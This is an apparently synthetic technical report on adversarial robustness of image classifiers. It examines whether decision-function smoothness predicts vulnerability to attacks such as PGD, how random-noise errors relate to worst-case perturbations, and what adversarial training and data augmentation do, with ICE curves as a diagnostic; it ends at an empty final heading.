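# Smoothness of a Model's Decision Function as a Sign of Adversarial Vulnerability, and the Effect of Data Augmentation

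## Adversarial examples, sensitivity and augmentation

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Since about 2013, researchers have known that changing a picture too slightly for the eye to notice can often make a neural network return the wrong label. One possible reason is that the network's function is too sensitive, meaning that its output changes a lot when its input changes very little. If so, measuring this sensitivity should identify vulnerable models before anyone attacks them, and training that makes the function smoother should protect them. Data augmentation, which means training on altered or synthetic examples alongside the original ones, is an obvious candidate because most people who train image models already use it. Both ideas are plausible, but whether they hold depends on how one defines sensitivity and what counts as fooling the network.

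### Scores, margins and budgets

The network computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The decision function maps an input to these scores and then to the label. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. If a photograph gets 4.0 for "cat", 3.1 for "dog" and less for every other class, the label is "cat" and the margin is 0.9.

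Scores in a standard network vary continuously with the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, that the label nevertheless changes abruptly wherever an input crosses a decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for the top score. Every classifier that uses more than one label therefore has such jumps, and they matter more the closer they lie to the inputs that people care about.

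The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* defines an adversarial example as an instance with small, intentional changes to its features that cause a false prediction. To make "small" precise, researchers set a limit on the change, called the perturbation budget ε, and choose a norm to measure it. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The customary L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3 per cent of the range.

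Much of the research on this subject uses CIFAR-10. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. With three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes every number by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that L2 budget changes each value by only 2.3 steps out of 255, although the attacker may also use all of it to change a single value by half its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) accordingly treats 0.5 in L2 as the weaker threat. A claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless it specifies both the norm and the budget.

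### Two risks

There are two common ways to count failures. Here f is the classifier, x is a test input, y is its true label and x′ is any point within ε of x. The wrong-label risk is the probability that some x′ has f(x′) ≠ y. The label-change risk is the probability that some x′ has f(x′) ≠ f(x), whether or not f(x) is correct. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) classifies the definitions in use and calls these two "corrupted instance" and "prediction change".

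Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 30 of those 90 lie within ε of a decision boundary. Of the 10 it mislabels, 4 lie within ε of a boundary. The wrong-label risk is 40 per cent, which includes the 30 images that an attacker can make the model mislabel and all 10 that it already mislabels, since every input lies within ε of itself. The label-change risk is 34 per cent, which includes the same 30 images and the 4 mislabelled images near a boundary. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, is 60 per cent.

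The gap between label-change risk and wrong-label risk can be far wider. A model that labels every image "cat" has a perfectly smooth decision function and a label-change risk of zero, because its label never changes. Its wrong-label risk on the CIFAR-10 test set is 90 per cent, because only 1,000 of the 10,000 images show cats.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the wrong-label risk into natural error (inputs the model gets wrong without an attack) and boundary error (inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of a boundary). In the example above, natural error is 10 and boundary error is 30. Smoothness is directly relevant only to boundary error. The paper's toy example shows that reducing one error can increase the other. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates every ε. A classifier that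 labels every point correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can make it mislabel every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can increase its error.

Diochnos and colleagues advise against this way of counting. In the toy case, the true label changes within ε, so a classifier that changes with it has made no mistake. They would compare f(x′) with the true label of x′, which gives the perfect classifier zero risk. If the true label stays fixed within ε, their measure agrees with the wrong-label risk, but it agrees with the label-change risk only if the model also classifies the original input correctly. Assuming a fixed label is reasonable for photographs at ε = 8/255, and it is convenient because nobody has labels for the perturbed points.

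### What "smooth" can mean

People who call a decision function smooth may have any of three properties in mind.

Smoothness can mean a small slope. The input gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the model's scores with respect to each input value, gives the slope at a single point. The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which the scores change anywhere in a small region around an input. If that rate is at most L, a step of length ε inside the region changes the scores by at most Lε.

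Smoothness can also mean that the slope changes slowly from place to place. A linear classifier's slope does not change at all, but it can still be steep. *Adversarial Examples* attributes the success of one simple attack to near-linearity, which lets many tiny changes, each in the direction that raises the model's error, add up to a large change in the scores. When the slope changes slowly, its value at an input is a good guide to how the scores change nearby, which helps an attacker.

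In the last sense, a model is smooth if its label changes at few points near an image. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) introduced a measure of this under the name "prediction-change stress", though decision-function roughness is a plainer name. To compute it, one draws random points at distance exactly ε from each image (the preprint uses 1,000 per image), records the share that get a different label from the image itself, and averages over images. The measure counts only label changes, although the preprint motivates it through the Laplacian, an operator built from second derivatives, which can make it seem to measure bending. If the same class keeps the highest score around an image, the roughness there is zero, however sharply the scores bend.

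Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 makes both slope and bending a thousand times larger but leaves every input's label unchanged. Slope therefore can't be used to judge vulnerability unless it is compared with the margin, which gives a guaranteed safe distance around each input. An ICE curve, which plots the prediction as one feature of an input varies, can show slope, bending and label changes together, but only along a single line through the input space.

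### Typical and worst perturbations

Sensitivity also depends on whether the perturbation is chosen by an adversary or at random. The usual adversarial risk takes the largest loss within the budget for each test input, where a higher loss means a worse prediction. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) propose replacing that maximum with an average over random perturbations. Their argument is a good one when there is no attacker. For example, scanners in different hospitals add random noise to medical images. A network that withstands 95 per cent of such noise overall may serve patients better than one that is fully robust on 80 per cent of scans but often fails under random noise on the rest. They offer the average as a complement to the worst case and do not claim that it measures resistance to an adversary.

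Measured roughness can be zero at an image where the label-change risk is 100 per cent. If a CIFAR-10 image lies at an L2 distance of 0.1 from a flat decision boundary and the perturbation budget is 0.5, an attacker can cross the boundary using a fifth of the budget. A random step of length 0.5 moves almost entirely parallel to the boundary, because only one of the 3,072 dimensions leads to it. The step's typical progress towards the boundary is 0.5 divided by the square root of 3,072, or about 0.009, which is an eleventh of the distance needed. Sampling a thousand random points would almost certainly reveal no label change.

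This matters because *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* presents its stress measure as an approximation to the label-change risk when the dimension and the sample are large. High dimension justifies drawing points from the surface of the ball, since nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the surface. But it does not make the share of points that change label a measure of whether any such point exists. Roughness may still be useful for ranking models if those with nearer boundaries tend to score higher on it, but only experiments can show whether they do.

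### Attacks and adversarial training

Nobody can check every point within the budget, so researchers search for points that the model gets wrong. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the input or at a random point nearby, computes how the loss changes with each input value, and takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest permitted one, then repeats the process. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues report that this older attack, with a budget of 0.3, cut the accuracy of an ordinary network on handwritten digits from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent.

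The risk under attack is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies after a stated attack. It can only understate the true wrong-label risk, because a weak search misses some adversarial examples. Certified accuracy can underestimate the model's robustness but not overestimate it, because it counts only inputs with a proof that no perturbation within the budget succeeds.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make weak searches rarer. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Using different attacks guards against gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead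 the attack to nearby adversarial examples. On 49 published models with deterministic defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. Robustness figures from before 2020 therefore deserve some suspicion.

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that solve

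minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and δ the perturbation. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the model then trains on the perturbed inputs that PGD found. With seven PGD steps per training example, Mądry and colleagues obtained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2 per cent on clean images after ordinary training.

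TRADES, the variant that Zhang and colleagues proposed, separates the two goals. Its loss has an accuracy term, which compares the prediction at the original input with the true label, and a smoothness term, which compares that prediction with the one at the worst nearby point. The smoothness term, which does not use the true label, is in effect a trainable substitute for changes in the predicted label, and a weight sets its importance relative to accuracy. In their toy case, putting all the weight on smoothness produces a classifier that always predicts "positive".

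These methods have improved a good deal. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined at 8/255 classifies 93.6 per cent of clean images correctly and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. But on clean images, the accuracy of those models is still, on average, about 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

### Kinds of augmentation

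Augmentation is older and cheaper, and most people adopt it for the sake of ordinary accuracy. Classical augmentation applies changes that a person has judged harmless to the label: a horse flipped left to right is still a horse. Mixing augmentation blends examples. MixUp, for instance, might average two images pixel by pixel, 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent ship, and train the model to answer "70 per cent cat, 30 per cent ship". Noise augmentation adds a small random number to every colour value. Augmentation with generated data trains a separate model to produce new pictures. In *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* that model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which receives a label such as "frog" and outputs a synthetic frog. (The "adversarial" in its name refers to a contest between two networks during training and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

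The preprint includes noise in its general description of classical augmentation, but noise should be considered separately. Wang and colleagues show that training on one fresh random perturbation of each input amounts to minimising their average-case risk, and takes no more computation than ordinary training. Training with noise therefore directly targets typical sensitivity, but this result doesn't establish whether it also protects against the worst case.

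Adversarial training also adds altered inputs to the training data, and some textbooks describe it that way. This report treats it separately because it searches for the model's current weaknesses at every step, usually within the same perturbation limit as the final test, whereas flips, blends and random noise ignore those weaknesses. Counting it as augmentation would make it trivially true that augmentation helps. The two can also be combined, as when Mądry and colleagues used random crops and flips while training their CIFAR-10 network against PGD, so the effect of augmentation has to be examined separately in ordinary and adversarial training.

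It is still unclear whether a rough decision function indicates that an attacker can fool the model, since roughness is an average over random points and the attacker needs only one. It is also unclear whether augmentation, which is chosen without reference to any attack, reduces the risk under attack or only makes the model less sensitive in directions that no attacker would take.

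## What theory says about sensitivity and vulnerability

If the slope is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed. A large slope removes this guarantee but does not by itself show that a successful attack exists.

### The margin bound

Suppose a model labels an image "cat", with a score that exceeds the score for "dog" by m, and that within a distance R of the image this gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. To change the label to "dog", an attacker has to reduce the gap to zero. A step of length r within this region reduces it by at most Lr, so a successful step there must be at least m/L long. Since L describes only the region within R, the guaranteed distance is m/L or R, whichever is smaller.

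Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved this for every classifier whose scores have continuous derivatives. Their L is the largest norm, over all points in the region, of the difference between the two classes' input gradients. For an attacker with an L2 budget, the norm is the ordinary length of that difference. For an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the difference's entries, because the attacker may change every input value at once and the effects add up.

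The calculation has to cover every rival class. If "dog" trails the predicted class by 0.9 and that gap changes by at most 1.5 per unit of L2 distance, no step shorter than 0.6 can produce "dog". If "ship" trails by 2.0 but its gap changes by up to 5 per unit, a step of 0.4 might be enough. The guaranteed distance is then 0.4, set by "ship" even though "dog" is the runner-up, and it is below the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

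An ideal robust classifier would be almost constant within each class and change steeply only between classes. A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space would reflect those steep transitions and guarantee robustness only over a uselessly short distance, so Hein and Andriushchenko use a local constant. For networks with one hidden layer, their local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. A larger region allows a longer guaranteed distance but may include steeper parts of the function, so the theorem uses the radius R that gives the longest distance. The computation needed to calculate the local constant L grows rapidly as layers are added, so for deep networks the practical problem is how to estimate it.

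### When a steep slope proves vulnerability

The bound implies nothing about steps longer than m/L. Suppose the gap at distance t along some line through the image is 0.9 + 0.1 sin(1000t), and that moving perpendicular to the line leaves it unchanged. Its slope reaches 100, so the guaranteed distance is only 0.009. Yet the gap never falls below 0.8, so no step changes the label. The guaranteed distance can be this short because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, and the gap may be that steep only over a very short stretch, or only where it is growing.

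Proving that an adversarial example exists near an image requires the slope to stay steep all the way to the decision boundary. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gives such a condition for two-class models. If the gradient of the gap has length at least β at every point that gets the same label as the image, the decision boundary lies within m/β of the image, where m is the gap at the image, because an attacker can keep reducing the gap at a rate of at least β until the label changes. The sine function fails this condition because its slope keeps returning to zero.

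They also cover slopes that vary slowly. Suppose the gap is 0.9 and its slope at the image is 3 per unit of distance, and the slope changes by at most 4 per unit. After a distance s in the steepest downward direction, the gap is at most 0.9 − 3s + 2s², which reaches zero before s = 0.42. After a distance s in any direction, it is at least 0.9 − 3s − 2s², which is still positive at s = 0.25. The nearest boundary is therefore between 0.25 and 0.42 away. If the slope could change by 100 per unit, the downhill path might level off after 0.03, with the gap still at 0.855, so the slope at the image would no longer give an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

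A slowly changing slope, which is one meaning of smoothness, can be used to prove that a model is vulnerable, whereas a small slope protects the model if the margin is large enough.

### A linear model with 3,072 inputs

A linear model shows how sensitivity and vulnerability can differ. Suppose it has two classes and 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each input has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. For one image, the gap between the two class scores is 0.9. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

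Changing one value by the full budget moves the gap by 0.0003. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 3,072 values goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically moves by 0.0003 times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.017 (one standard deviation). An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change lower the gap. The changes then add up to 0.96, which lowers the gap from 0.9 to −0.06 and flips the label. This assumes that every colour value can move by 8 steps without going below 0 or above 255.

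To do the same damage, the coin tosses would have to produce a result 52 standard deviations from the average. The attacker's pattern flips the label even with 101 of its 3,072 signs wrong.

Hein and Andriushchenko's bound is exact for linear models. Here the absolute values of the gradient add up to 30.72. Dividing the margin of 0.9 by this sum gives an L∞ distance to the boundary of about 0.029, or 7.5 steps on the colour scale, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change the label but one with a budget of 7/255 cannot. In L2 the gradient has length 0.55 and the boundary is 1.62 away, more than three times the usual budget of 0.5. At this image, the model therefore withstands the standard L2 threat but not the standard L∞ threat of 8/255.

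The decision function has the same slope everywhere, so a test for jumps or bends will find none. The slope is also small in each input, so moving one colour value across its entire range changes the gap by only 0.01.

### Gradients and input dimension

The attack on the linear model works because thousands of tiny effects add up, so larger images should be easier to attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much easier. For small ε, an L∞ attack raises the training loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's partial derivatives with respect to the inputs.

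Goodfellow and colleagues predicted in 2015 that this sum would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, which is true if the weights stay the same size. But network designers start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, roughly in proportion to 1/√d, to keep the layer's output on the same scale. The sum then grows as d/√d, or √d. In the linear example, doubling the height and width of the image gives 12,288 inputs and halves the weights to 0.005. Random signs still move the gap by 0.017, while the worst signs move it by 1.93, twice as far as before.

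Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for most standard feedforward architectures at initialisation, almost regardless of how the layers connect. The growth depends on holding the change per pixel constant. With weights of order 1/√d, the L2 length of the gradient does not grow, so a perturbation of fixed L2 size does no more damage to a large image than to a small one. The growth returns if the perturbation's L2 size rises with √d, which is necessary to allow the same change to each pixel.

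Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the effect of input dimension on vulnerability to the classifiers. Other theorists had attributed it to the data, under assumptions that spread the inputs fairly evenly over all dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that neighbouring pixels in images become more alike as resolution rises, and that extra detail ought to make classification easier. Their argument is reasonable for photographs, but their proof covers only untrained networks, and the evidence for trained ones is experimental. In their experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary training and adversarial training with PGD, and it weakened as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

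They also found a one-to-one relationship between a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability, which directly supports using slope as a warning sign. This slope is best measured on test images, because gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images. They also observed that training beyond the point of lowest training loss could still improve test accuracy but severely reduced robustness, since the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients.

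The same first-order calculation explains part of what adversarial training does. Training on an equal mixture of clean inputs and small single-step attacks amounts to penalising slope by adding ε/2 times the gradient norm to the ordinary loss.

### Random directions and the shortest route

In the linear example, the worst perturbation had about 55 times the effect of a typical random one, or roughly the square root of 3,072. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, related robustness to worst-case and random perturbations for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries.

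The square root arises because a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√d along the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is at distance r, a random straight line must therefore usually travel roughly √d × r before crossing it, although individual lines vary a good deal.

The 2016 paper also covers attackers who can perturb the input only along combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) × r. If m is one per cent of d, this is only about ten times as long as the best possible perturbation, and may still be hard to see.

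For this to hold, the boundary must be nearly flat. The paper measures flatness by pressing balls against the boundary from both sides and finding the largest that fits at the most sharply curved point. For a random subspace with one per cent of the dimensions, the ball's radius has to be at least 500 times r. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, it has to be at least 15,000 times r. These conditions are hard to check in a trained network, so the researchers tested the prediction itself on four networks. Two were small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and two were trained on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. The researchers searched for the shortest successful perturbation in the full space and in random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the ratio of the subspace length to the full-space length was within 10 per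 cent of √(d/m) for every network and subspace size.

That is good evidence that the boundaries were nearly flat close to ordinary images, at least in networks of that period. It is somewhat indirect, because each distance came from a search that may have missed shorter perturbations. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundaries also looked almost straight, except where those of different classes met. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including correlated noise and the rounding of pixel values.

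### What random sampling reveals

If the boundary near an image is flat, one can work backwards from the share of random points that change label to the boundary's distance. Draw points at distance ε from the image in random directions. Their progress towards the boundary follows very nearly a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε/√d. A point changes label if its progress exceeds r, the distance to the boundary. If a share p of the points do so, then

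r ≈ −Φ⁻¹(p) × ε/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is negative whenever p is less than a half. For p = 0.5 per cent it is −2.58, and in 3,072 dimensions r is 2.58/55.4 of ε, or about 5 per cent.

| Share of random points that change label | Distance to a flat boundary, as a share of ε | Distance if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.012 |
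| 1% | 4.2% | 0.021 |
| 0.5% | 4.6% | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.028 |
| 0.0001% | 8.6% | 0.043 |

Even a low flip rate is therefore alarming. If one random point in a thousand changes label, an attacker probably needs less than 6 per cent of the budget ε. The absence of flips is much less informative. A thousand draws without a label change rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a boundary closer than about 5 per cent of ε, so there could still be a boundary within the attacker's budget.

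A measured roughness can't be converted into a typical distance to the boundary, because the formula applies to one image at a time and decision-function roughness is an average over many. Suppose one image in a hundred lies almost on a boundary, so that half of its random neighbours change label. This image alone gives the test set a roughness of 0.5 per cent. The average would be the same to several decimal places whether the boundaries of the other 99 were at a tenth of ε or at ten times ε.

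When the decision boundary is curved, the share of random points that change label can overstate or understate how close the boundary is to the image. If the region with the image's label is a ball of radius 0.99ε centred on the image, every random point at distance ε changes label, yet an attacker needs 99 per cent of the budget. Conversely, an attacker can use a thin spike of another class that reaches almost to the image, but random points will practically never land in it.

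### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the flat-boundary formula on real networks. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, which moves an image a distance of about σ√d. Substituting σ√d for ε gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of noisy copies the model misclassifies. If a linear model misclassifies 1 per cent of copies at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies are about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

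For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained with and without noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with boundaries further away than its errors in noise implied. They conclude that adversarial examples appear roughly where one would expect, given how often the same networks fail in noise, and are therefore not surprising.

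Estimates for single images can be badly off, because the wrong class they are based on may not be the nearest one. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which gives an estimated distance of 0.246 to that class. PGD found an image that the model labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong class, it reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

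A second result, which assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary, follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compactly a region of given probability can be arranged. If a model errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below a half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape gives a shorter median distance. At σ = 0.1, keeping the median noisy copy at least 0.5 away from an error would require an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. However, the theorem concerns noisy copies, and a clean image may be further from the nearest error than they are.

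The five networks that Ford and colleagues examined were already close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, they attribute most of the benefit of adversarial training around noisy images to fewer errors in noise, and little to a better-shaped boundary. This evidence suggests that sensitivity to random noise and vulnerability to attack have largely the same cause, and that a model can't improve much on one without improving on the other.

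### Stable in noise, open to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem to reach the opposite view. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For every correctly classified image, they followed the gradient of the loss, tried 256 step lengths up to an L2 distance of 5, and recorded the shortest that changed the label. Where this attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length, and checked whether any changed the label.

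The results below are medians over the nine problems that pair each class with the next one on the list, for test images.

| CIFAR-10 measurement | Median |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.80% |
| Correctly classified images that the attack changed | 89.96% |
| Of those, images that any of 2,000 random perturbations changed, at up to 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% |
| The same at up to 5 times | 2.57% |
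| The same at up to 10 times | 40.57% |

When random perturbations are five times as long as a successful attack, 2,000 attempts fail on about 97 per cent of images that are vulnerable to attack. The figure for ten times the length ranged from 6 to 45 per cent across problems. Because ImageNet images have about 150,000 values, theory predicts that random noise should be even less effective on them, and it was. The attack succeeded on 94 and 97 per cent of images for two pre-trained networks, while random perturbations ten times as long changed the labels of only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of those images.

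Still, 41 per cent is far more than a flat boundary would produce if the attack had found the nearest point on it. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary should cross it about once in 70 million draws, so 2,000 draws per image should find a label change for about 3 images in 100,000. The most likely explanation is that the attack, which tries only one direction, often misses the nearest point. Random sampling, though inefficient, can reveal this weakness if the noise is large enough. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changed the label of a cat picture at a distance of 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 also changed it. If the boundary is flat, that rate puts it at a distance of about 0.61, less than a third of the distance the attack found.

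Sutton and colleagues also prove that such successes are rare. If a flat boundary is at distance r and one draws points uniformly from a ball of radius ε around the image, the probability that a point changes label is at most ½(1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2). For an image 0.1 from the boundary and a ball of radius 0.5, the bound is less than 3 in 10²⁸, so finding the adversarial example this way would take an infeasible number of samples. They object on the same grounds to defences that test an input by adding random noise to it.

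A classifier can be vulnerable without having large gradients. In the paper's simplest model, the points of each class fill a ball of radius 1, and the two centres lie 0.05 on either side of a flat boundary. The classifier is linear with a slope of 1. If the points are spread evenly through the balls in 3,072 dimensions, the theorems guarantee that the classifier labels at least 98.9 per cent of them correctly, and that a step of 0.1 in the worst direction leaves at least 98.9 per cent with the wrong label. A random step of the same length leaves at most 4.2 per cent with the wrong label. Both the accuracy and the vulnerability result from the high dimension. Nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary but only about 0.05 away from it.

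Even a small margin between the data and the decision boundary can make a classifier perform very well under random noise while leaving it open to attack. In a variant of the theoretical model with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, many points lie extremely close to the boundary, and random perturbations still change some labels, however high the dimension. If the half-balls are separated by any fixed distance, the probability that a random perturbation changes the label falls exponentially as the dimension grows.

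Sutton and colleagues disagree with Ford and colleagues mostly about how much noise to use. Ford and colleagues raise the noise for each image until errors appear, which takes perturbations tens of times longer than the attack. Sutton and colleagues mostly use shorter perturbations, which produce hardly any errors when the boundary is flat. Noise has to be much larger than the attacker's budget to be a useful test.

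They also differ on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the boundary further away on average, though less than adversarial training did. When Sutton and colleagues trained with uniform noise of up to 0.5 per colour value, accuracy fell on all nine problems they report, and their attack still succeeded on 74 to 99 per cent of correctly classified test images. But their attack can change an image by an L2 distance of up to 5, ten times the usual limit, so a modest improvement in robustness would barely change its success rate.

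### Attacks within a small subspace

An attacker may be limited to a subspace of k dimensions, a case between a single random direction and the full input space. Dohmatob and colleagues define the subspace's fooling rate as the share of inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary with a step of length at most ε inside the subspace. For a linear model and a random subspace, the attacker can push an input across if its distance r from the boundary is at most about ε√(k/d), which agrees with the √(d/m) rule.

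In one example, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and a flat boundary passes through the centre. With d = 10,000, a typical input has length 100. An attacker who searches a random subspace of 100 dimensions, one per cent of the total, can change the label of at least 68 per cent of the inputs on one side of the boundary with a step of length 10. A random step of the same length changes the label of about 3 per cent.

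This helps explain why people can attack a model without seeing its parameters. Dohmatob and colleagues cite a method that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of roughly 150,000 in an ImageNet picture and succeeds more than 98.6 per cent of the time. By the square-root rule, an attack restricted to so few values should need a perturbation only about ten times longer than an unrestricted one.

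For curved boundaries, their lower bounds on the fooling rate depend on how well the subspace lines up with the model's gradients, how large those gradients are, and how quickly they change. The proofs cover only two-class models. They apply to neural networks at initialisation or when training barely changes the parameters, but not to fully trained networks in general. In experiments, the bounds also held for trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including an adversarially trained one, though they were often well below the measured rates.

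Some subspaces are far more dangerous than random ones. If the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, a few dimensions contain most of the directions an attacker needs. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradient directions at 1,000 inputs and found the direction they had most in common. When they moved separate test inputs along this direction, the share of predicted labels that changed rose rapidly with the length of the step.

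## Sweeping inputs to expose erratic predictions

One direct way to look for erratic behaviour is to change an input in steps and plot the model's prediction at each step. This sweep only requires querying the model, so it also works when gradients are unavailable or useless. It covers only one line through the input space, but it shows where the prediction changes along that line, how sharply and how often.

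### Individual conditional expectation

The simplest sweep varies one feature of one case. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named the result an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve. They designed it for tables of data, in which each row is a case (a patient, say, or a house) and each column is a feature. The procedure for one feature is:

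1. Take one case and keep all its other features at their actual values.
2. Set the chosen feature to each value that occurs in the data, one after another, and record the model's prediction each time.
3. Plot the predictions against the feature values, and mark the case's actual value on the curve.
4. Repeat for every other case.

A table of 1,000 cases requires up to a million predictions per feature.

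The curves start at different heights because the cases differ in their other features, which can make their shapes hard to compare. The centred form subtracts from each curve its value at a common reference point, usually the feature's lowest or highest value in the data, so that all the curves meet there. Goldstein and colleagues drew centred curves for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts house prices in districts of Boston. As the age of the homes increased, the predicted price rose in some districts and fell in others, and the curves came to differ by up to about 14 per cent of the price range.

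The derivative form plots the slope of each curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes across cases underneath. In the Boston model, the slopes were near zero for homes younger than about 60 years, but above that age some were positive and others negative. This form is designed to find interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The published software smooths each curve before calculating its slope, which flattens any jumps. To find jumps, it's better to take the differences between neighbouring points on the raw curve.

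### What the average hides

Averaging the ICE curves of all cases gives the partial dependence plot, which is older and widely used. Goldstein and colleagues show how misleading it can be with simulated data. Three features vary between −1 and 1, and the outcome is

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise.

Moving X₃ from just below zero to just above it raises the expected outcome by 8 when X₂ = 0.8 and lowers it by 8 when X₂ = −0.8. A boosted-tree model fitted to 1,000 simulated cases learned this pattern, and its individual curves changed abruptly between X₃ = −0.025 and X₃ = 0.025. The rises and falls cancel when the curves are averaged, so X₃ appears to have no effect in the partial dependence plot.

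These jumps are correct, since the simulated outcome changes at zero. Real outcomes may have thresholds too. In a clinical example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), predicted risk is low for one category of an electrocardiogram feature and higher for the other two. A jump in the predictions is a reason to check whether the outcome changes at the same place, and it is a mistake only if the outcome doesn't.

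Averaging can also hide a jagged curve. Suppose a model's predictions for one case are 0.20, 0.48, 0.22, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.50 at six evenly spaced values of a feature. For another case they are 0.20, 0.04, 0.42, 0.21, 0.58 and 0.50. The average of the two is a straight line: 0.20, 0.26, 0.32, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50. Averaging over many smooth cases can hide a jagged one even without this cancellation. If 99 cases follow the straight line and one follows the first jagged curve, the average differs from the line by at most 0.0022.

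### Scoring a curve

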